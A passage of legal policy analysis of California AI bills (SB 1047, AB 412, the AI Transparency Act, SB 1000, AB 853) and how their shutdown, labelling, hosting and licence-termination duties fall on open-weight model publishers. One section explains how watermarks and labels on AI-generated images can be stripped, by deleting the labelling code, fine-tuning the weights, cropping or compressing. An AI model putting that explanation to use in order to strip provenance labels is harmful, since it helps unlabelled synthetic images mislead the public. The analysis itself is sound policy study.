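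A developer who rarely checked her email could have faced severe penalties. Each day after the deadline was a separate violation worth at least $1,000, so a reply 60 days late could have cost $60,000. A late amendment required the owner to give 30 days' notice before suing and allowed the developer to avoid the suit by replying within that time.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) defended the bill by arguing that artists often need an expensive lawsuit to find out whether a developer used their work. The committee approved the bill without a dissenting vote. LegiScan's *CA AB412* records that the Appropriations Committee then placed it on the suspense file, a list of bills set aside for a later decision. Appropriations held the bill there on August 13. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) confirms that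 the session has ended, so supporters would need a new bill. Committees can hold a bill without giving a reason, so its failure doesn't show that senators found the amended version unworkable.

### Matching duties to knowledge and control

The amendments to both bills moved towards the principle that a duty should depend on what a person knows and controls. They limited SB 1047's shutdown requirement to models the developer controlled, and AB 412's search to records the developer kept. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face similarly proposed that responsibility should reflect each party's ability to cause or mitigate harm.

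The word "cause" matters because a publisher fully controls whether to release a model. The principle therefore supports strict duties before release, including a ban on publishing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It counts against requiring a publisher to guarantee what strangers later do with the model. SB 1047's final duty of care was mostly consistent with this principle, since a court would have judged the developer's own conduct. The drafters could have made that clearer by stating that a developer that had tested properly, including with refusals removed, would not be liable for modifications it could not reasonably have foreseen.

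Before release, a bill should hold developers responsible for dangers that ordinary testing would have revealed, not just those they actually knew about, because a developer that runs no tests will know of no dangers. After release, actual knowledge is a fairer standard, since developers have no practical way to inspect copies held by strangers.

### Whether this rewards giving up control

Critics can reply that the principle rewards developers for giving up control. Suppose two companies build equally capable models. One offers its model only as an online service, and the other publishes the weights. If a shutdown law covers only the copies a developer controls, the first company must be able to stop every copy, while the second escapes that duty for most copies because publishing the weights made them impossible to recall.

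The objection is strongest where developers lose almost nothing by giving something up. AB 412 would have required developers to keep the requests they received, but not their training data. A developer could have deleted its datasets after training and truthfully answered that it had no records to search. A bill can prevent this by requiring developers to keep relevant records for a fixed period. SB 1047 would have required them to keep safety test results while the model was publicly available and for five years afterwards.

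Publishing weights lets competitors offer the same model, so few companies would do it just to avoid maintaining a shutdown system. But a company that already wants to publish should still have to account for the control it is giving up. A bill could require large developers to modify a model as a hostile user would, test the result, and record why release is acceptable when they cannot reverse it. It could also encourage them to offer the model through their own service for a few months first, while they can still observe misuse and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights should not cancel an existing duty, such as reporting an incident the company discovered the day before.

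With these additions, the principle can be stricter on open releases than on closed ones. If tests show that a model is dangerous without its safeguards, a company that keeps the weights private may be able to offer it safely behind filters and account checks. The company behind release D could not rely on those measures after publishing the weights, so it might have to keep the same model private.

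## Requiring labels in AI-generated content, and the duty on download sites

The California AI Transparency Act requires a label that is very hard to remove. A publisher can build a label into an image model's software before release, but this may not satisfy the Act, because people who download the weights can change both the software and the model. The Act now covers even the smallest publishers, and from January 1, 2027, it will restrict what hosting platforms may offer.

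### What the Act requires

The text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) gives covered providers two main duties.

One requirement is to include a latent disclosure, a machine-readable label, in every image, video or audio file that the system creates or alters. Text needs no label, and neither do minor changes such as cropping or resizing. The label must provide, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page, the identity of the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be compatible with widely recognised industry standards.

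The provider's other duty is to offer a free verification tool that lets anyone upload a file or enter a web address to find out whether the provider's system made or altered the content. Other software must also be able to use the tool. The provider must collect feedback on how well the tool works, and the tool may not reveal personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has agreed.

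SB 1000 dropped a third duty, to offer users a visible label, so open publishers have one less feature to build. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels can imply that all unlabeled content is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that visible labels are the easiest for consumers to notice.

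The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a provider is in violation counts separately. A violation lasting 30 days costs $150,000. The Act sets a fixed amount, not a maximum, so a court has no obvious way to charge a volunteer less than a large company. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, and if they win, the provider also pays their legal costs.

The Act has few exemptions. One covers video games whose content does not come from users. Another, which lasts until 2029, covers systems designed mainly as assistive technology, such as a voice model for people who have lost their speech. Anyone who falsely claims this exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation. The Act doesn't exempt small providers, non-commercial releases or research.

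### From a million users to none

The governor signed SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, less than two months after the Act took effect on August 2. The bill removed the Act's threshold of one million monthly visitors or users and took effect immediately, so small providers had no time to prepare. In August, Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) had warned that the bill could vastly expand the Act's scope.

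The Act has no cut-off date for older systems. If a volunteer posted an image model in 2023 and Californians can still download it, the model is publicly accessible now. Leaving it online without a label throughout October and November would be 61 daily violations, or $305,000 in penalties.

The old threshold suited open releases poorly because a publisher cannot count their users, but a volunteer with a dozen users could be certain she was below it. Supporters of the change wanted labels on all AI-generated content, and any threshold based on users or revenue would exempt some of it. The legislature could have kept a lighter duty for small providers, as it did in SB 53, but gave them the same duties and penalties as the largest companies.

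### What release A's publisher has to do

The volunteer behind release A could argue that she only modified someone else's image model by fine-tuning it and has not "produced" a system, since AB 2013 expressly covers people who modify systems and this Act doesn't. That argument is risky because she has published new weights that generate different pictures. An open source coalition that includes the code host GitHub reads the Act as directly covering developers who modify and deploy AI systems.

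She could also argue that a file of weights is only part of a system. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) explains that the labelling rules in the EU's AI Act apply to systems such as apps and web tools, but not to the models inside them. Providers of open-source systems do have to comply. But California's Act defines a generative AI system as an artificial intelligence that can generate synthetic content, and doesn't mention a user interface. Its rule for hosting platforms also treats offering the weights for download as a way of making a system available. A California court would therefore probably treat her model as a system.

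If the Act covers her, she doesn't have to build a verification tool. SB 1000 lets a provider direct users to someone else's tool if that tool complies with the Act and can read the labels in the provider's content. This option matters a lot to her because most volunteers couldn't run a public checking service indefinitely.

The drafters wrote the option with online services in mind. The third party's tool must be clearly accessible "through the user interface" of the provider's system, but release A has no user interface. People load the weights into whatever image software they like. She can put a link to the tool on the download page, and a court might accept that as the nearest equivalent, but the text does not provide for it. A bill could solve this by adding "or on the page from which users download it".

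She still has to provide a label that the tool can read. It must include the covered provider's name, which is awkward for someone who publishes under a pseudonym. If the original model already labels its pictures, that label names the original provider, not her, so she would have to add a second label or replace the first.

### Why people with the weights can remove a label

Image software usually adds a label after the model has finished the picture. It can attach metadata to the file or change the pixels slightly to form an invisible watermark. Either way, labelling is a separate step in a program that runs on the user's computer.

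A company running an online service labels each picture before users receive it, but someone who has downloaded the model can skip that step. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) note that this can be as simple as removing one line of code, and conclude that watermarks added this way offer open releases little or no security. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say more generally that external safeguards are worth releasing with a model, but that users can easily disable them.

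Labels from closed systems can also disappear once a picture starts to circulate. In a letter supporting SB 1000, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that helps people document events on video, explained that Content Credentials, the dominant labelling technology, uses cryptography to tie a label to the exact contents of a file. Cropping the picture therefore breaks the link. The Assembly committee adds that screenshots and file compression can strip watermarks. It also says that someone can feed a real photograph into an AI system and get it back unchanged except for a watermark that marks it as fake.

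With an openly released model, a user can also produce any number of pictures that never had a label. A drafter can't fix this by requiring a stronger watermark if the user can switch off the program that adds it.

### Marks trained into the weights

Researchers have tried to remove the separate watermarking step by training the model itself to produce marked pictures, so that there is no line of code to delete. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, describes such a mark as an intrinsic characteristic of what the model generates.

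Many image models first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a component called a decoder turns into pixels. Rebuffi and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained two small networks together. One adds a faint pattern to the compressed version, and the other reads the pattern from the finished picture, even after the picture has been edited, for example by cropping or compression. The researchers then trained either the image model or its decoder to produce pictures with the pattern already in them.

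The pattern carries a 64-bit message. Before training it into a model, the researchers tested it as a separate step on 50,000 pictures. Across various edits, the reader recovered an average of about 95 percent of the bits, or about 61 out of 64. If an unmarked picture gives random bits, the chance of 61 or more matching is about two in a quadrillion, so a typical edited picture would still be easy to recognise. Combining several edits reduced the accuracy to 84 percent. A watermark added directly to the finished pixels did better on both measures, but a user can switch that kind off.

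A mark in the weights can still fade when someone trains the model further. *OpenMarkX* (2025) measured this for text models, which the Act's labelling duty does not cover. With the detector set to flag 5 percent of unmarked text by mistake, its method detected 70 percent of marked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37 percent after 1,500. Earlier methods did worse. Image marks may last longer or fade sooner, but any further training changes the weights that hold them. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards in any model, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

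The volunteer could therefore accidentally damage a mark in the original model by teaching the model a new drawing style. She could add her own mark using the code that Rebuffi and colleagues have published. But in their experiments, training a decoder took 10,000 steps with 16 pictures in each, or 160,000 pictures counting repeats, which is 200 times the number of drawings in her dataset. She would also need a suitable pattern and a reader for it.

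Even a perfectly durable mark of this kind would not meet all of the Act's requirements. The message is fixed during training, so every picture carries the same one. It could contain a number that leads to a web page with the provider's name and the model's version, but neither the message nor the page could give the time and date when a user made a particular picture. Only the software running the model can add that information, and the user can switch off that software's labelling.

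### Two readings of "technically feasible"

SB 1000 begins the labelling duty with the words "To the extent it is technically feasible". It then lists criteria, including that the label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Whether anyone can lawfully publish the weights of an image model depends on how these two phrases are read together.

On the lenient reading, the opening words qualify the whole duty, including the requirement that the label be permanent. If someone who holds the weights can remove every known label, the publisher has to include the best label it can and isn't in violation when someone removes it.

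On the strict reading, a removable label does not satisfy the Act. A city attorney could also argue that permanent labels are feasible, because a company can keep its weights private and label every picture on its own servers. On that argument, publishing an image model's weights where Californians can download them would itself violate the Act.

The lenient reading is more convincing. The opening words come before the entire list of criteria, and the Assembly committee explained that the labelling requirements apply only as far as technically feasible. The Act also has rules for licensees who modify a system so that it no longer complies, which would make little sense if the Act required every system to prevent such changes. Nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that the legislature meant to ban open image models.

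But even under the lenient reading, it is unclear how much a publisher must do. Training a mark into the weights is technically feasible for Meta. The word "technically" suggests that cost and skill don't count, so the volunteer may have to do it too. She might argue that the Act requires only what is feasible for someone in her position. Unlike a company, she probably can't pay for a legal opinion and will have to guess.

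A drafter can avoid the problem by specifying what the publisher must do at release. For example, a bill could require the publisher's own software to add a standard label by default and the download page to explain how to keep it working. It could state that a later change by someone else does not put the publisher in violation. It could also require larger companies to train a mark into the weights once a recognised standard for such marks exists.

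### The duty on hosting platforms

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), from January 1, 2027, a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the disclosures described in the labelling section. SB 1000 made this duty much broader, without amending it, by changing who has to label.

Under AB 853 alone, release E, the hub that hosts the other four models, could have argued that it had to check only systems from providers with more than a million users, because no other providers had to label anything. SB 1000 removed that argument, so the hub must now check every image, video or audio model on its site, including release A.

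| Release | Must its publisher label content? | Must the hub check for labels from January 1, 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| A: volunteer's image model | Yes, as far as technically feasible | It must not knowingly offer the model without them |
| B: university's text model | No, because the Act does not require labels in text | Probably not |
| C and D: startup's and large company's models | Yes, if they generate images, video or audio | Same as A if they do |

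The answer for release B is only "probably" because the Act is loosely worded. Its definition of a generative AI system includes text models, and a text model "does not place disclosures" of any kind. Read literally, the hosting duty could prohibit the hub from offering it. A court would almost certainly read the duty as covering only the disclosures the Act requires, but the drafters could have written that limit into the text.

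The definition of a hosting platform is faulty too. It covers websites where people can download source code, and "model weights a generative artificial intelligence system by a resident of the state". The word "of" is missing after "weights", and it is unclear whether the resident makes the system or downloads it. The National Law Review takes the definition to mean sites that make weights or code available to California residents.

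The bill's history supports that interpretation. In July 2025, the definition covered websites that made a system available "for use by a resident of the state", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). Legislators later replaced use with downloading but left "by a resident of the state" in place. SB 1000 repeated the definition without correcting it.

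Large online platforms, such as social networks, have duties under the Act only if they have more than two million monthly users. The Act sets no such minimum for hosting platforms. A university's download server counts as a hosting platform, and so does the volunteer's own website if she posts the weights there. She would then have duties both as a provider and as a host.

### What a hub has to know

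California legislators had tried a hosting ban before, in AB 3211, a 2024 bill that died on the Senate floor. The bill treated download sites as distributors even if they had not made the systems they offered, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* warned that the bill could seriously hamper the development of open-weight generative models.

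AB 853 at first had a similar ban. In August 2025, the bill still prohibited hosts from offering unlabelled systems, even unknowingly, and prohibited tools designed mainly to remove labels, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). By September, it prohibited hosts only from knowingly offering such systems, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The enacted law leaves out the ban on removal tools.

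The Act does not define "knowingly". Suppose the hub, release E, receives a complaint with twenty unlabelled pictures and clear evidence that they came from release A. If its staff run the model and also get unlabelled pictures, the hub knows. If the volunteer writes on her page that the model has no label, an employee who reads the page also knows. It is less clear whether general knowledge is enough. Anyone who runs a hub understands that many open image models lack labels, but this does not identify a particular model, and a court should require knowledge of the model in question.

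A hub usually can't tell from a file of weights whether the model's pictures will have labels, so it has to generate some and put them through the provider's verification tool. If this takes five minutes per model on a specialised processor, testing 100,000 models would take about 8,300 processor-hours and cost about $17,000 at the $2 hourly price used earlier, which a large hub can afford. It would be harder to set up the different software that different models need and to manage the security risk of running strangers' code. A university running a small server would struggle to test even a few hundred models.

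A hub that tests a model and learns that it doesn't comply must remove it, so a hub may be able to stay within the law by never testing. Under SB 1000, providers need not monitor their licensees, but this protection doesn't extend to hosting platforms. Cautious hubs may require uploaders to certify that their models comply, or block downloads from California. Either policy could keep out volunteers who don't know what the Act requires of them.

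The penalty for hosts is also uncertain. The Act fines any violator $5,000 per violation, but the rule that treats each day as a separate violation lists only covered providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices. A court could reasonably conclude that daily penalties don't apply to hosts. A very large hub might still count as a large online platform, because that term includes file-sharing platforms with more than two million monthly users.

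| Unlabelled models that the hub knowingly offers for 30 days | If days do not count separately | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| 100 | $500,000 | $15 million |
| 1,000 | $5 million | $150 million |

These figures treat each model as one violation, which the Act doesn't specify. Actual enforcement will probably be much more limited. According to the floor analysis, California's Department of Justice expected to need two lawyers, an analyst and a legal secretary to enforce AB 853, and had no money for them in its existing budget. But a hub's lawyers will still look at the largest figure when deciding whether hobbyists' models are worth hosting.

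### The case for the hosting duty

People already use open image models for serious abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The Assembly committee says open models have made "nudification" apps cheaper and easier to use, and cites a 2024 case in which fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school.

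A labelling rule does little against this abuse. People who make such images can switch the label off, and a label would not undo the harm to a student whose classmates have seen the picture. The hosting duty is also poorly suited to stopping the abuse, because it depends on whether a model labels its pictures. It would let a hub offer a nudification model that labels them, but not the volunteer's harmless drawing model if that model doesn't. Legislators who want hubs to remove models built for abuse should directly prohibit hosting them.

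The duty makes more sense as a way to reach ordinary users. Most people who make pictures with free software will not change its settings, so a label that is on by default would appear in many more pictures than one that publishers may omit. From January, large online platforms must detect labels that follow widely adopted standards and show users the information in them. If a model doesn't label its pictures, platforms have no label to detect. WITNESS argues that if only some AI content has labels, the public will learn to distrust them. It was defending the rule on ending licences, but its argument applies equally to hosting.

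As a large hub, Release E could also do what individual publishers can't: give every uploader standard labelling software and run one verification tool for all of them. The volunteer would then only have to tick a box. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, objected that AB 853 imposed duties before compliance tools were widely available. A shared service like this would answer much of that objection for small publishers.

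The Act doesn't require hubs to provide such a service, and its penalties give them a reason to turn small publishers away. A better version would require large hubs to offer labelling software and apply the ban only after someone had notified the hub about a specific model, with evidence. The publisher could then have 30 days to add a label before the hub had to remove the page. This would fit Slater's proposal to base duties on actual knowledge and control, since a hub that has received evidence knows about the model and can take down its page.

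## Requiring providers to end a licence: the dispute over California's SB 1000

The original California AI Transparency Act required providers to revoke a licence if they learned that the licensee had disabled the labelling. This was an attempt to control copies already in circulation. Legislators rewrote the duty three times in 2026, while open-source publishers and free-software advocates argued over whether an open licence could comply with it.

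### When an open-source licence ends

Permissive licences let people do almost anything with a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, change and distribute the work. Recipients must meet a few conditions, such as passing on the licence text and marking the files they changed. A separate patent licence ends for anyone who files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent. The MIT licence uses neither word, but it also has no termination clause, and developers generally treat it as permanent.

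Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes the work, or a version of it, to use the same licence and provide the source code. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL). Permission under version 3 lasts as long as the copyright and is irrevocable provided the recipient meets the conditions. Someone who breaks a condition loses the permission automatically, but a first-time violator who stops within 30 days of the copyright holder's notice gets it back. People who received copies from the violator keep their permission.

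Some open-weight models have licences that are easier to end. Meta can terminate its Llama 3.1 licence, which is not an open-source licence, if the recipient breaches it, and the recipient must then delete the model.

| Licence | When permission can end | Can the publisher end it because someone removed the labelling? |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Patent permission ends if the recipient brings a patent suit over the work | No |
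| MIT | The text gives no occasion | Probably not |
| GPL version 3 | Automatically, if the recipient breaks a condition | No, because none of its conditions requires labelling |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Meta may end it for a breach | Only if the terms forbid removing it |

Whether US copyright law protects model weights is also unsettled. If it doesn't, someone who already has a copy may not need the publisher's permission to use it, and ending the licence might achieve little.

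### The clause from 2024 to the enacted text

The 2024 clause took effect on August 2, 2026, for providers with more than a million monthly users. Their contracts had to require licensees to keep the model able to label its output. If a provider discovered that a licensee had removed that ability, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee then had to stop using the model, and the state or a local government could ask a court to order it to stop.

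| Version | What the provider had to do about a violation | Provider's deadline | What the licensee had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 law | Revoke the licence | 96 hours | Stop using the system |
| SB 1000 as introduced, February 2026 | Revoke the licence | 48 hours | Stop using the system |
| Amended June 9 | Terminate the authorisation of an "identifiable" licensee | 72 hours | Stop using the system or making it available |
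| Amended August 21 and enacted | Terminate the authorisation or send a notice | 72 hours | After a notice, fix the system or stop, and report back within 96 hours |

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) confirms that the bill initially halved the time for revoking a licence. The bill also removed the minimum number of users, so a volunteer would have had two days to do what existing law gave large companies four days to do.

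The June amendments made the duty easier to meet. A provider no longer had to act against someone it couldn't identify, and the bill now stated that providers did not have to monitor or investigate their licensees. But the amendments also widened the duty, which had applied when a licensee made the system unable to label its output and now applied to any modification that left the system out of compliance with the Act. Licensees had to stop distributing the system as well as using it, and this covered any copy or modified version.

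The June version also required the licence to contain certain terms, according to the bill texts published by CalMatters. One was that the system stay in compliance, as far as technically feasible. Another let the provider revoke, suspend or terminate a licensee's permission if the licensee's changes broke the Act. A publisher could not have used an unmodified Apache or MIT licence, because neither contains these terms.

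### The coalition's objection

GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked for changes to the June version. GitHub explained that open-source licences are made perpetual and irrevocable so that developers can rely on each other's work. A duty to revoke them would conflict with widely used licences and could create uncertainty throughout the software supply chain.

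The Apache text strongly supports the first part of this argument. The GPL supports it only for people who follow its conditions, and the MIT licence does not address the question. The supply-chain point is weaker than it sounds, because the clause ended only the offender's permission, and companies that kept the labels would have kept their rights. Still, every product built on the model would have depended on a permission that could end, and a company's lawyers would have had to check the conditions.

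The coalition also considered the duty unnecessary, since the Act already covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems. The Act probably does cover someone who publishes an altered model for Californians to download. But the labelling duty does not apply to someone who removes the labelling from a model at home and posts only the pictures, because nobody else can access that person's system. The licensing clause was the only part of the Act aimed at that use.

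### The European alternative

The coalition proposed following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that sign the code must prohibit, in their terms of use or documentation, the intentional removal of metadata markings (labels attached to a file). Publishers of systems and models under free and open-source licences need only alert users to this "best practice" in the documentation. They don't have to change the licence or act against individual users.

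The code acknowledges that signatories cannot guarantee what people further down the chain will do, and it does not hold them responsible for it. It also exempts legitimate work such as security audits and research. California's clause has no such exemption, so a researcher who removes a label to test how well it resists removal could trigger the same procedure as someone producing fake photographs.

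Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission, but the AI Act requires AI-generated content to be marked. The Commission and the code's drafters treat the code as a way to show compliance with that requirement. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), released by Senator Josh Becker's office, three of the experts who led the drafting called the European marking and detection rules "aligned" with California's. The two sets of rules differed greatly on licences at the time, since California still required revocation within 96 hours.

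A publisher can fully meet the European requirement on the day of release. Its weakness is that it doesn't oblige the publisher to act on learning that a company has removed the labels and is selling unmarked pictures. Someone else has to notice, and the authorities have to find the company themselves.

### The Software Freedom Conservancy's reply

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software and copyleft licences, thought the coalition was wrong about licensing. Its template letter for supporters, *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026), acknowledged that the drafting could be better but found "no fatal flaws" for open source. Kühn (2026) gave the Conservancy's full argument in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. He supported the Act's aims and accused the companies of using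 open source as a pretext to avoid work that would benefit their users.

Kühn accepted that licences such as MIT are irrevocable, but pointed out that they let a redistributor add terms. A company could therefore publish a model under the MIT licence with an extra term that met California's requirement.

He is right about what these licences permit. The Apache licence expressly allows different terms for a modified version, if the redistributor still meets Apache's conditions. But a licence that ends if someone makes a particular modification doesn't let every recipient modify the work freely, so many people would not call it open source. The publisher also can't add the term to copies that people already hold. If a model had been available under the plain Apache licence since 2023, its publisher would have had a duty to end permissions that the licence makes irrevocable.

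**The GPL already deals with conflicting legal duties.** Under section 12 of GPL version 3, people who cannot satisfy both the licence and another legal obligation may not distribute the work ("you may not convey it at all"). Kühn concluded that if California's law ever conflicted with the GPL, everyone from the original company to its licensees would have to stop distributing the system.

Section 12 of the GPL resolves such conflicts by ending distribution. The coalition complained that publishers could not comply and keep releasing models under open licences, and Section 12 would produce the same result. It also binds only people who need the GPL's permission, and a company that owns the copyright in its whole model can distribute it without relying on the GPL.

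Kühn's example doesn't quite match the clause either. In it, the original company itself failed to meet the labelling rules, whereas the duty to end the licence arose when a *licensee* changed the system.

He also noted that the GPL terminates automatically when someone violates it, and that SB 1000 had replaced "revoke" with the GPL's word, "terminate". The word refers to different events in the two texts. A person's rights under the GPL end when they break its terms, for instance by withholding source code. Someone who removes the labelling and shares the modified source code has complied with the GPL, so its termination clause does not apply.

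If a court rejected this analysis, Kühn thought a term added under Section 7 of the GPL could solve the problem. That section lets people add six kinds of restriction to material they contribute, such as a requirement to preserve author attributions or to mark modified versions as different from the original. A duty to keep labels in every generated picture doesn't clearly fit any of the six, and recipients may remove an added restriction that falls outside them. A future version of the GPL could include such a duty, but works released only under version 3 would keep their current terms.

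**The systems are not free software.** Kühn argued that the generative systems in wide use run secret software on company servers. He said GitHub had named no open system that the clause would obstruct because none existed. The template letter also stated that none of the companies released an "end-to-end" generative system under an open-source licence.

GitHub's post gives no example, but it could have cited FLUX.1 schnell, an image model whose weights Black Forest Labs released under the Apache licence in 2024. The company did not release the training data, so the model may well fail the Conservancy's test for a complete free-software system. But the clause applied whenever a provider licensed its system to someone else, whether or not the system passed that test. A publisher who grants an irrevocable licence to the weights cannot revoke it just because the training data is secret.

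Kühn's arguments show that a company could have complied with the June version by writing a new licence, but not that someone using the standard licences unchanged could have complied. This matters for volunteers, who rarely write their own licences.

### WITNESS's case for termination

WITNESS, the human rights group, adopted the Conservancy's analysis but added that a provider's labels protect nobody once a licensee has removed them. It argued that ending the licence was then the only way to stop the licensee from using the system without labels, and that doing so closed the gap "at the source". The duties of large online platforms would not begin until 2027 and would not reach a licensee who altered the system itself. WITNESS asked the legislature to keep the clause as drafted.

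This is a good argument when the licence is commercial. A company knows who its customers are and can sue a customer that breaks the contract, and the customer will probably want to keep buying the product.

The argument is weaker for downloaded weights, because a volunteer is unlikely to sue someone who keeps using a copy after she ends the licence. "Only tool" is also an overstatement, because a licensee that publishes the altered system probably becomes a covered provider, itself subject to penalties.

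The June version also had an enforcement problem. The existing penalty section allowed court orders against licensees who broke a rule in subdivision (c) of the labelling section. SB 1000 moved that rule to subdivision (b) without updating the penalty section's reference to it, so the state would have struggled to get a court order against the licensees WITNESS wanted to stop.

### What the August amendments changed

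Four days after WITNESS wrote, legislators replaced the clause. An Assembly analysis published by CalMatters described the new version as a "notice-and-cure" provision that took account of "common digital licensing practices".

Under the procedure, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, a provider that licenses its system must tell the licensee what the Act requires of the licensee. If the provider later knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to terminate the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee who receives a notice must fix the system or stop using it and making it available, and report which it did within 96 hours. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports doing neither, the provider must report the licensee to the Attorney General.

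The new text resolves the conflict with open-source licences. The Act no longer requires special licence terms, and a publisher who cannot terminate a licence can send a notice instead. The duty to stop comes from the statute, so the permission in the licence can stay in place. A provider that was sued in August or September for failing to revoke a licence is also protected if its conduct is lawful under the new text.

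The coalition did not get the European rule, under which a warning in the documentation would have been enough. WITNESS lost mandatory termination, though known offenders still face a consequence. For open releases, the notice may work better than termination would have, because it gives the licensee a chance to restore the labels and, if they refuse, identifies them to the state.

Under the new version, the duty to fix the system or stop applies only to a licensee who "receives a notice". If a provider simply terminates the licence, the Act doesn't require the licensee to stop, and the provider has to rely on its own rights in court. A drafter copying this clause should apply the duty to stop both when a licensee receives a notice and when the provider terminates the licence.

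The August amendments also deleted the provision on court orders against licensees. A licensee who ignores a notice is now a "violator" and owes $5,000. The rule that counts each day as a separate violation does not mention licensees.

### Release A under the enacted procedure

Suppose the volunteer behind release A posts her image model under the Apache licence with software that labels each picture. She has to tell licensees about their obligations when she provides the licence. The simplest way is to put a paragraph on the download page and a copy in the folder with the weights, though the Act doesn't specify whether that is enough notice for people who download the model without contacting her.

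One of her twelve users, a print shop owner, writes to ask for help with an error. He mentions that he deleted the labelling code because it slowed his computer down.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, March 1, 2027, 9 a.m. | The volunteer reads his email, and her 72 hours begin |
| Wednesday, March 3, 9 a.m. | She emails him a notice, which he receives at once |
| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | Her deadline for sending the notice |
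| Sunday, March 7, 9 a.m. | His deadline for reporting that he has fixed the system or stopped |
| After March 7 | If he hasn't reported, or has done neither, she must report him to the Attorney General |

She can do all of this with two emails and a report. The June version would have required her to terminate his permission by March 4, but the Apache licence would have given her no right to do so.

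The notice has to tell him that his system breaks the Act and that she must report him if he doesn't comply. A volunteer may not know this, and a friendly reminder to switch the labels back on would not be enough. The Attorney General could help by publishing a standard notice. The Act requires that office to set up a way to receive reports, but sets no deadline for doing so or for providers to report.

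If she reads his email and forgets about it, she could owe $5,000 for each day after March 4. Ten days would cost her $50,000, while the printer who removed the labels would probably owe $5,000 for ignoring a notice. A fairer rule would penalize a non-commercial publisher only if she had ignored a request from the Attorney General to send the notice.

She is also a licensee, because she built her model from someone else's. If her fine-tuning weakened a mark in the original model and she added no label of her own, the original publisher could send her a notice. She would then have 96 hours to add a label or take down her page and stop using the model, which is a short time for someone who works on it at weekends. The GPL gives first-time violators 30 days, and a state could allow the same for people who earn nothing from a model.

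### Unknown recipients and passed-on copies

Most people who download open weights do not give their names, and the Act does not define "identifiable". Suppose the volunteer finds an altered copy of her model on a forum, posted by someone using a pseudonym. If the forum lets her send a private message, she can deliver a notice without knowing who the person is. A court might consider that person identifiable, or it might require a real name. Since the procedure depends on reaching the licensee, a bill could define an identifiable licensee as one for whom the provider already has a working contact address.

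The Act does not require a publisher to look for violations, but anything she happens to learn can create a duty. A cautious publisher might therefore stop answering technical questions, which would leave users with less help and the state with fewer reports.

Passing the model on creates a larger gap. If the printer gives his altered copy to a friend before the notice arrives, he has to stop distributing it but doesn't have to get the copy back. The volunteer has no duty to send the friend a notice, even if she knows his name, because the procedure applies only when a licensee "modified" the system, and the friend has modified nothing. The friend can go on making unlabelled pictures. Even if he offers the altered model for public download, the labelling duty may not apply to him, because it isn't clear that he "produced" a system.

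It is also unclear what counts as modifying the system. People can load the volunteer's weights into other image software that never adds labels. She could argue that the system includes her labelling software, so leaving it out modifies the system. A user could reasonably reply that they didn't change the weights or her code, and only left the code unused.

No licensing rule can close these gaps completely, because the publisher has no contact with most of the people who hold copies. A bill could reach more of these people by placing a duty directly on anyone who knowingly publishes a version with its labelling removed, even if someone else removed it. The original publisher would then only need to include a standard notice with the weights and forward any specific evidence they receive.

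## Deciding whether to exempt open releases

SB 1000's final licensing rule helped open publishers by letting them send a notice instead of ending a licence. A legislature can go further and exempt open releases from a bill. The exemption helps only publishers the bill would otherwise cover. In SB 53, exempting open weights would help the company behind release D but not the volunteer or the university, whose models are already below the threshold. In AB 2013, which has no threshold, the same exemption would help all three.

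### The options

A drafter has five main options, and one bill can combine several of them.

| Option | Volunteer behind release A | Company behind release D |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Has every duty | Has every duty |
| Full exemption for open releases | Has no duties | Has no duties, including those it could easily meet |
| Conditional exemption | Has no duties if she meets the conditions | Has no duties if it meets the conditions |
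| Lighter duties for open releases | Has a short list of duties | Has the same short list, unless the bill excludes large companies from the relief |
| Careful definitions | Falls outside the bill, or has only duties she can meet | Has duties that suit what it controls |

SB 53 mainly uses the last option, and the AI Transparency Act uses the first.

### The case for relief

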